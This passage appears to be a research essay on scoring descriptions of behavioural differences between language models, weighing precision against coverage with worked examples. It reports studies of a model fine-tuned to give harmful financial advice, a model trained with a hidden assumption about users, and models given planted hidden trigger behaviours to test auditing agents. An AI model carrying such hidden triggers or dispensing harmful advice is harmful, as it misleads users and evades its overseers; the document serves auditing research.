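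### A baseline for two datasets

The most direct equivalent of REV's empty reason would be the statement "model A wrote this response", attached to each of A's responses. But that statement reveals every label, so no description could add anything. Jiang, Lu and colleagues found the same problem with true-or-false questions.

A better baseline describes the datasets instead of the individual item. The reader knows which two models are under comparison and what the prompts were, and sees each response without its source. Let $a_0$ be the share of responses whose source this reader guesses correctly without a description, $a_1$ the share with it, and $a^*$ the best share anyone could achieve. The description then accounts for

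$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{a^* - a_0}$$

of what the reader still had to learn.

In the running example, $a^*$ is 75%. A reader who knows nothing about how the models write starts at 50%. One who already knows that A uses more tables starts at 64% by guessing "A" for every response with a table and "B" for the rest.

| Description | Reader who knows neither model | Reader who knows about the tables |
|---|---|---|
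| "was written by model A" | 0% | 0% |
| "is a response" | 0% | 0% |
| "contains a table" | 56% | 0% |
| "declines the request" | 24% | 55% |
| the pair | 80% | 55% |
| the pair, or "ends with a question" | 100% | 100% |

So the pair's original score of 80% is its score for a reader who knows neither model. For the second reader, the score falls to 55%, all of which comes from "declines the request". Measured in bits, which is closer to REV, the score for the second reader is 51%.

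The baseline doesn't rule out a description that lists A's 1,000 responses. That list still scores 200% on the discovery sample, so this view also requires scoring descriptions on held-out data.

This requirement removes "contains news from 2008", which a length penalty, a test on new data and a blind check all fail to reject. A reader who knows that the collections come from 2007 and 2008, and can see the date on each article, already guesses every source correctly. But then "mentions a bank rescue" can't improve the reader's guesses either. Because the baseline already equals the best possible accuracy, the score becomes zero divided by zero.

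RORA's remedy suggests printing each article once with a 2007 date and once with a 2008 date, then checking which descriptions still help a reader tell which dataset the article came from. "Mentions a bank rescue" might still help, but the date no longer would.

Somebody would still have to decide that the date is a leak, and RORA's automatic method for finding leaks isn't suitable here. A word that predicts the answers to many unrelated questions is suspicious, but a description of a dataset difference is supposed to predict the source of many items. A small model trained to tell A's responses from B's might rely first on the tables, and treating them as a leak would remove a real finding.

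### Restatements nobody thought of

A baseline removes only the restatements that someone included in it. Suppose the reader knows the models' names but not that A's developers trained it on forum posts. The description "was written by the model trained on forum posts" gives only a response's source, yet it might improve the reader's guesses by prompting them to look for slang. The reader has learned something about model A, but the description hasn't identified anything in the responses.

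Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that an explanation can easily score well while unintentionally restating what the reader already knows. They tested explanations of text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by occupation. A language model read the explanations and predicted the classifier's output for new texts. When it could see the class names, the explanations made little difference, apparently because it mostly sorted the biographies itself.

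An earlier version of the test tried to prevent this by replacing the names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues added an "explanation" that only named the class, for instance by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it outscored every real method of the kind they compared, because the predictor could use it to translate the labels and sort the biographies as before. Removing the word "surgeon" wouldn't help, since a synonym would reveal the same thing.

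The predictors in these experiments were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently. Poché and colleagues recommend that every such comparison include an explanation that merely leaks the label. For dataset differences, one could score "was written by model A" alongside the real descriptions and be suspicious of any that score no higher.

Their result also affects how to run a blind check. If the reader knows the datasets only as "A" and "B", a description that reveals what A is will help them guess which dataset each item came from, and so will look like a finding. It is safer to tell the reader at the start what both datasets are and hide only the source of each item.

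## How much precision to give up for coverage

Rejecting uninformative descriptions can still leave more true ones than anyone wants to read. A comparison of two models may find forty real differences when a developer has time to read about five. If the number of descriptions is fixed, covering more of the difference means choosing broader ones, which tend to be less reliable. The choice is then between a description that seldom applies but is always right and one that nearly always applies but is often wrong. The five views differ most on this choice.

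### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They compared two methods of describing how models differ, using three pairs of models: a Qwen model and a copy trained on risky financial advice, a Gemma model and a copy trained to assume the user is a woman, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods generated descriptions from the models' answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers tested those descriptions on 500 other prompts.

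In one method, a language model notes the differences between two models' answers to each prompt. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of remark, and then groups similar remarks. The language model condenses each group into one description, and the program attributes it to the model that most of the remarks named. If fewer than 65% of the remarks named that model, the program drops the group.

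The other method adapts the sparse autoencoder of Jiang and colleagues. Kempf and colleagues gave it each prompt along with the answer, because the meaning of "yes, you should" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. They also asked for 40 descriptions instead of ten.

For each description and test prompt, a blind judge picked the answer that fitted the description better, or neither. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picked an answer. Accuracy is the share of those picks that went to the model the description was about. Accuracy corresponds to precision, and frequency is close to coverage but also counts wrong picks.

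Three language models also rated each description from 1 to 5 on interestingness and abstraction, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Interestingness is how much the difference would matter to a practitioner or researcher if it were real. Abstraction runs from 1, for single words and punctuation marks, to 5, for general ways of reasoning or dealing with users. A higher abstraction rating isn't always better, since a very abstract description may be too vague to act on.

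Jiang and colleagues had used a single number, the validity. Kempf and colleagues show what the equivalent number for pairs of answers combines. Suppose the judge makes $n_+$ right picks and $n_-$ wrong picks on $n$ prompts. Frequency and accuracy are then

$$f = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad a = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}.$$

Right picks make up a share $fa$ of all prompts and wrong picks a share $f(1-a)$, so the combined score is

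$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{n} = fa - f(1-a) = f\,(2a - 1).$$

If the judge picks an answer only when the description is true of that answer and false of the other, this score equals the validity. Prompts where the description is true of both answers add equally to both models' rates and cancel out.

Kempf and colleagues illustrate the problem with two descriptions that get the same score. One applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, so it scores 0.1 × (2 × 1.0 − 1) = 0.1. The other applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time, so it scores 1.0 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1. On 500 prompts, the first gives 50 right picks and no wrong ones, while the second gives 275 right and 225 wrong.

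The tie is fair for a player guessing which model wrote each answer, because both descriptions give an expected total of 275 correct out of 500. With the rare description, the player gets 50 prompts right and guesses the other 450 at random, getting about half of those right. But only the rare description lets a player know that 50 particular answers are right.

Measuring completeness in bits breaks the tie in favor of the rare description. Without a description, recording which of two answers came from model A takes one bit per prompt. Over 500 prompts, the rare description saves 50 bits, while the universal one saves fewer than four because a 55% chance is close to even. So two reasonable measures of completeness give different weight to precision.

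### Harmful advice and short answers

The table shows the combined score for five of the descriptions that Kempf and colleagues report for the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The descriptions are shortened here.

| The altered model... | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives shorter, more concise responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.730 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
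| makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.167 | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often with too much confidence | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.160 | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.074 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| gives unethical, dangerous, or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.034 | 2.67 | 5.0 |

The description of short responses scores about 21 times as high as the description of harmful advice. The ratio is the same for completeness, which divides both scores by the same ceiling. But if the model answered a million similar prompts a day, 3.4% would be 34,000 pieces of harmful advice.

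A description of the altered model's harmful advice might add no coverage to a set that already contains "gives shorter responses". The altered model's responses averaged 68 tokens (word pieces), compared with 496 for the original, so its harmful answers were probably short too. If they all were, someone choosing descriptions purely for coverage would leave out the one about harm.

The interestingness ratings don't solve this. Multiplying each score by its rating only reduces the ratio from 21 to 13. Even if the raters had given harmful advice a 5 and short responses a 1, short responses would still have scored four times higher. The raters also found harmful advice less interesting than made-up facts, perhaps because they were instructed to penalise vague descriptions.

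In the third row of the table, broadening the description from "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice to "potentially harmful" advice that goes against common practice makes it apply to five times as many prompts, while accuracy falls by only 3.5 percentage points. Many developers would accept that trade, but the broader description is also milder, and a reader might take it to mean unconventional business tips.

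A more abstract description isn't always less accurate. In the comparison of two Gemini versions, one method's description was that the newer version uses tables to organise information, and the other's was that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. The first description was more abstract (3.0 against 1.33), slightly more accurate (96.5% against 95.7%) and slightly more frequent (11.4% against 9.2%). But averaged over all descriptions in the comparison, the method with the more abstract output was less accurate (63% against 72%).

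The five views would treat the harmful advice very differently:

- A balanced score ranks it far below the short responses. With F1 the ratio is 13 instead of 21.
- A charge for length would drop it. The description saves 17 bits on 500 prompts, while its eight words take 125 bits in the crude word code. It would need about 3,700 prompts to pay for itself. The description of short responses takes 140 bits and saves about 280.
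- A test on new data would keep it. The judge made 17 picks, all correct, and the chance of that from guessing is about 1 in 131,000.
- A blind check would probably keep it too, since nobody needs to know the source to recognise dangerous advice, though readers may disagree about what is unethical.
- For a measure of what the reader learns, the answer depends on the reader. Someone who knew about the training would expect bad advice on money but might not expect it on other subjects.

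When a description seldom applies, its precision is uncertain even if it has no recorded mistakes. With 17 correct picks out of 17, its true precision could still be as low as 84% at the 95% confidence level.

### A trait that hardly appeared in the answers

A set of descriptions can score highly and still miss the behavior that researchers trained into a model. For the Gemma model trained to assume a female user, both methods found only side effects, such as repetitive text, made-up facts and shorter responses. The description of shorter responses had 97.3% accuracy and 83.0% frequency, for a combined score of 0.79.

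Kempf and colleagues first checked that the training had worked. When asked what to wear to a wedding, for example, the model assumed it was talking to a woman. They then had a language model rate how likely each of the 1,000 discovery prompts was to bring out this assumption, and only 57 were good candidates. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both the original and altered models. Both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A larger test on 513 promising prompts gave the same result.

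Even a much stronger effect would have scored badly. If the altered model had assumed a female user on all 57 prompts and the original on none, the frequency would have been 5.7% and the combined score at most 0.057. The short responses would still have scored about 14 times as high.

The judge was also inconsistent about what counted as the trait. It labeled one travel guide as assuming a female reader because the guide recommended modest dress "especially for women", but labeled another guide with the same phrase as neutral.

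The ceiling doesn't reveal the omission, because an estimate from these prompts would also miss a trait that hardly appears in the answers. A list could account for 100% of the difference detectable with these prompts and still leave out the assumption.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts instead of using a fixed set. It compares up to five answers from each model and follows up on anything unusual for at most ten rounds. The researchers ran this agent on the same Gemma model, and it too found only side effects. One was that the altered model no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. The researchers attribute this result more to the altered model than to the agent, since training a model to have one trait often changes it in other, more obvious ways.

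The agent found differences between ordinary models that a random sample of prompts might rarely reveal. When asked for instructions for committing severe violence or making weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline to its refusal, even when the prompt didn't mention self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro gave a helpline only when the prompt mentioned self-harm.

### Choosing a set of descriptions

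So far each description has been scored separately, but a reader gets a list, and a description's value depends on what else is in the list. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) gives a method for choosing a list. The system sorts one collection of texts into groups and describes each group. A language model proposes 30 to 50 candidate descriptions, a second model decides which texts each one fits, and a solver selects a fixed number of the candidates.

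The aim is for exactly one selected description to fit each text. If $m_x$ is the number that fit text $x$, the penalty for that text is

$$f_\lambda(m_x) = \begin{cases} 1 - m_x & \text{if } m_x < 1 \quad \text{(a miss)} \\ 0 & \text{if } m_x = 1 \\ \lambda\,(m_x - 1) & \text{if } m_x > 1 \quad \text{(an overlap)} \end{cases}$$

and the solver looks for the selection with the smallest total. A text that no description fits costs 1, and each extra description that fits a text costs $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues usually set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

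Suppose the solver has to choose two of three candidate descriptions of a set of 100 responses. "Contains a table" fits 50 of them, "declines the request" fits 40 others, and "is a response" fits all 100.

| Selection | Misses | Overlaps | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "contains a table" and "declines the request" | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| "contains a table" and "is a response" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
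| "declines the request" and "is a response" | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

If the solver penalises only misses, either selection that includes the catch-all gets a perfect score. Similarly, the shortest tag descriptor can be one that is true of everything. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, the solver selects the two informative descriptions instead.

This protection depends on the informative descriptions covering nearly everything. In the running example, they cover only 450 of A's 1,000 responses, so selecting them gives a penalty of 550. Selecting "declines the request" and "is a response" instead gives a penalty of $150\lambda$, because the two overlap on 150 responses. The pair with the catch-all therefore has the lower penalty unless $\lambda$ is above 3.67, about seven times the usual setting.

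Wang and colleagues work with a single collection, so the penalty can't directly detect a catch-all. With a second dataset, one can choose the set of descriptions with the highest joint validity, which is 0 for any set that contains "is a response".

Penalising overlaps usually helped in experiments with known groups. Removing the penalty ($\lambda = 0$) lowered the F1 for recovering the topics from 87 to 74 on one news collection and from 70 to 57 on another, but left it at 71 on a set of encyclopaedia articles. Greedy selection, which chooses descriptions one at a time for coverage, did even worse on all three, at 70, 55 and 65.

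Broad descriptions also displaced narrow ones in the encyclopaedia articles. For each of the 14 article categories, the researchers looked for the candidate description that fitted the largest share of articles. The best was "history" for companies, schools, buildings and means of transport, and "entertainment" for artists, albums, films and written works. Seven candidates were enough for all 14 categories. "History" would tell a reader very little about an article on a bus company, although using so few candidates looks efficient if only coverage counts.

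Wang and colleagues also tried penalising each description instead of fixing the number. For the encyclopaedia articles, the solver then chose eight descriptions rather than 14. The best selected description for each category fitted 59% of that category's articles on average, only slightly less than the 62% with 14 descriptions. A reader interested in a small category might still have wanted one of the six extra descriptions.

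On twelve realistic problems, such as sorting customer complaints, eight descriptions covered 66% of the texts on average, and 60% of the texts matched exactly one. Wang and colleagues call this a key limitation, but they argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into an incoherent group and creating a "delusion of 100% coverage".

### Reporting one combined number

The three main ways to report the result are one combined number, a curve of coverage at different levels of precision, and a separate list of rare but severe differences. Jiang and colleagues use a combined number to compare methods, averaging the frequency difference over each method's descriptions. They count a description as valid if the difference exceeds one percentage point, so rare behaviours can stay on the list, though at the bottom. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list includes opening with an eager offer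 of help (50.9 points more often than any other model they compared) and disingenuous or sarcastic agreement, often before describing troubling behaviour (1.2 points).

Other thresholds are less forgiving. Dunlap and colleagues' cutoff of 0.05, applied to the combined score, would have removed the harmful advice, at 0.034.

Jiang and colleagues also report a coverage figure for each set of descriptions, the share of prompts on which at least one description is true of the target model's response and of no other model's. This figure ignores cases where the description is true only of another model. Suppose two identical models each greet the user at random in half of their answers. "Greets the user" is then true only of the target's answer on 25% of prompts. Ten independent habits of this kind would give a coverage of 94%, even though the models are identical. First removing descriptions that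 lack a valid difference would prevent this extreme case, but the figure would still overstate how well weaker descriptions separate the models.

Every combined number has an exchange rate between right and wrong matches, and some scores let the user set it. In *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery*, Gamberger and Lavrač discuss the score

$$q_c = TP - c \cdot FP,$$

where $TP$ is the number of matches in A, $FP$ is the number in B, and $c$ is how many extra matches in A it takes to justify one more in B. With datasets of equal size, $c = 1$ ranks descriptions in the same order as validity. In the running example, the choice of $c$ decides the winner:

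| Value of c | Highest-scoring set |
|---|---|
| above 5 | "contains a table" |
| 3 to 5 | "contains a table" or "declines the request" |
| 0.44 to 3 | the same two, or "ends with a question" |
| below 0.44 | "is a response" |

*On the Trade-off Between Consistency and Coverage in Multi-label Rule Learning Heuristics* (2019) describes another adjustable score, the m-estimate. It equals precision when its parameter $m$ is 0 and approaches weighted relative accuracy as $m$ grows. With either score, the user still has to decide which setting to use.

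Gamberger and Lavrač leave that choice to an expert. They generated descriptions of patients at high risk of heart disease with a related score, $TP/(FP + g)$, using many values of $g$. A higher $g$ gives broader descriptions. A medical expert picked five, wanting short descriptions whose parts made medical sense together. All five were close to the curve of the best available trade-offs between right and wrong matches, but none was on it. A well-chosen exchange rate would therefore have narrowed the search but not reproduced the expert's choices.

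A single score combining precision and coverage is enough if readers do equally well with descriptions that have the same score but apply at different frequencies. One could test this by giving one group rare, reliable descriptions and another group common, unreliable ones with the same score, then asking both groups to choose a model for a particular job. If one group consistently chose better, the score would leave out something that mattered for the decision.

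### Reporting coverage at a fixed precision

One can set a minimum precision and maximize coverage above it, instead of setting an exchange rate between the two. Anchors, a method for explaining a classifier's individual decisions, does this. It makes a rule more specific step by step until at least one version reaches the required precision, then returns the qualifying version with the most coverage (*MAnchors*, 2025). *A Sea of Words* (2022) gives the usual minimum as 95%. It adds that the standard software looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the most coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and short rules tend to apply more widely.

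*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) applies a similar idea to sets of rules. Its method keeps only the rules that meet certain thresholds, then looks for a limited number of them that together cover the most.

The result depends on the minimum, so it is more informative to report coverage at several. For the running example, the curve would have these points:

| Minimum precision | Set with the most coverage | Coverage | Completeness |
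|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | "contains a table" | 0.30 | 56% |
| 0.90 | "contains a table" or "declines the request" | 0.45 | 80% |
| 0.85 | the same two, or "ends with a question" | 0.60 | 100% |
| 0.50 | "is a response" | 1.00 | 0% |

The last row shows that the catch-all description qualifies again when the minimum precision is no higher than the base rate. Precision also depends on the relative sizes of the datasets, so the same minimum can be strict in one comparison and lenient in another. Accuracy on pairs of answers avoids that problem because each prompt contributes one answer from each model.

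A small change in the minimum accuracy can reverse a ranking. In the table for the Qwen model, a minimum of 95% excludes the description about short responses, which is 94.2% accurate, but keeps the ones about "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice and "potentially harmful" advice. The second of these is broader and has the higher frequency, so it ranks first. With a minimum of 90%, the description about short responses ranks first by a wide margin. Reporting only one of these settings would be misleading.

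A curve is most useful for comparing methods. If one method covers more than another at every level of precision, it is better on these two measures, and nobody has to agree on a minimum. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how many mistakes the reader can tolerate. Kempf and colleagues publish average accuracy and frequency for their methods, and the distribution of each. Plotting the two together for sets of the same size would show whether the curves cross. Even a complete curve doesn't measure severity, because it counts a harmful answer and a short one equally.

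### Listing rare, severe differences separately

Kempf and colleagues recommend reporting frequency and accuracy separately, so that users can filter for rare, reliable differences or for common ones. Anyone can still calculate the combined score from the two figures. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* likewise separates the AUC in a description's own context from the AUC in other contexts.

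Research on individual models gives a stronger reason for a separate list. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviours too rare to appear in an average-case evaluation can do disproportionate damage when they occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that many harmful outputs that a supposedly safe model rarely produces would still occur at the scale of real use. A behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 has a 5% chance of appearing in a test of 500 prompts, but would occur about 100 times in a million prompts.

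Running more ordinary prompts would help, but it takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead constructs an unsafe version of the model to help estimate how often the original produces harmful outputs. This requires access to the model's weights and a judge model that can recognise the harm. It also requires knowing what harm to look for, whereas people compare two models partly to find problems nobody had thought of.

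Somebody also has to decide what counts as severe, which seems hard to automate, judging by the interestingness ratings. Rating only the possible damage might work better, since interestingness also depends on novelty and specific wording. A separate list of rare behaviours can include false alarms, so its descriptions need the same correction for multiple tests as any others.

The best evidence for a separate list would be that it helps auditors find severe differences without adding many false ones. Google DeepMind has already built much of what a test of this would need. The researchers gave a model hidden instructions that took effect only under certain conditions, such as replying in French when the prompt was under 30 words. All 50 of the agent's starting prompts met some of these conditions, but only four mentioned an animal and none had spelling mistakes, so the agent had to find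 those cases mostly by exploring on its own. The researchers also compared identical models, for which any reported difference is false, and found that the agent seldom reported one.

The agent was generally better at finding what had changed than at finding when the change occurred. In one successful run, it discovered that a model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, as six starting prompts did. In an unsuccessful run, the model switched to British spelling when the prompt contained spelling mistakes, but the agent reported a difference in how the model described itself.

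These planted behaviours were harmless. To test whether listing severe differences separately helps, researchers could plant a severe behaviour at several frequencies and give three groups of auditors the same findings in different formats. One group would see a ranking by combined score, another a curve, and the third a ranking plus the separate list. The list would justify its extra length if the third group noticed the severe behaviour more often than the other groups, especially at low frequencies, and raised no more false alarms about identical models.
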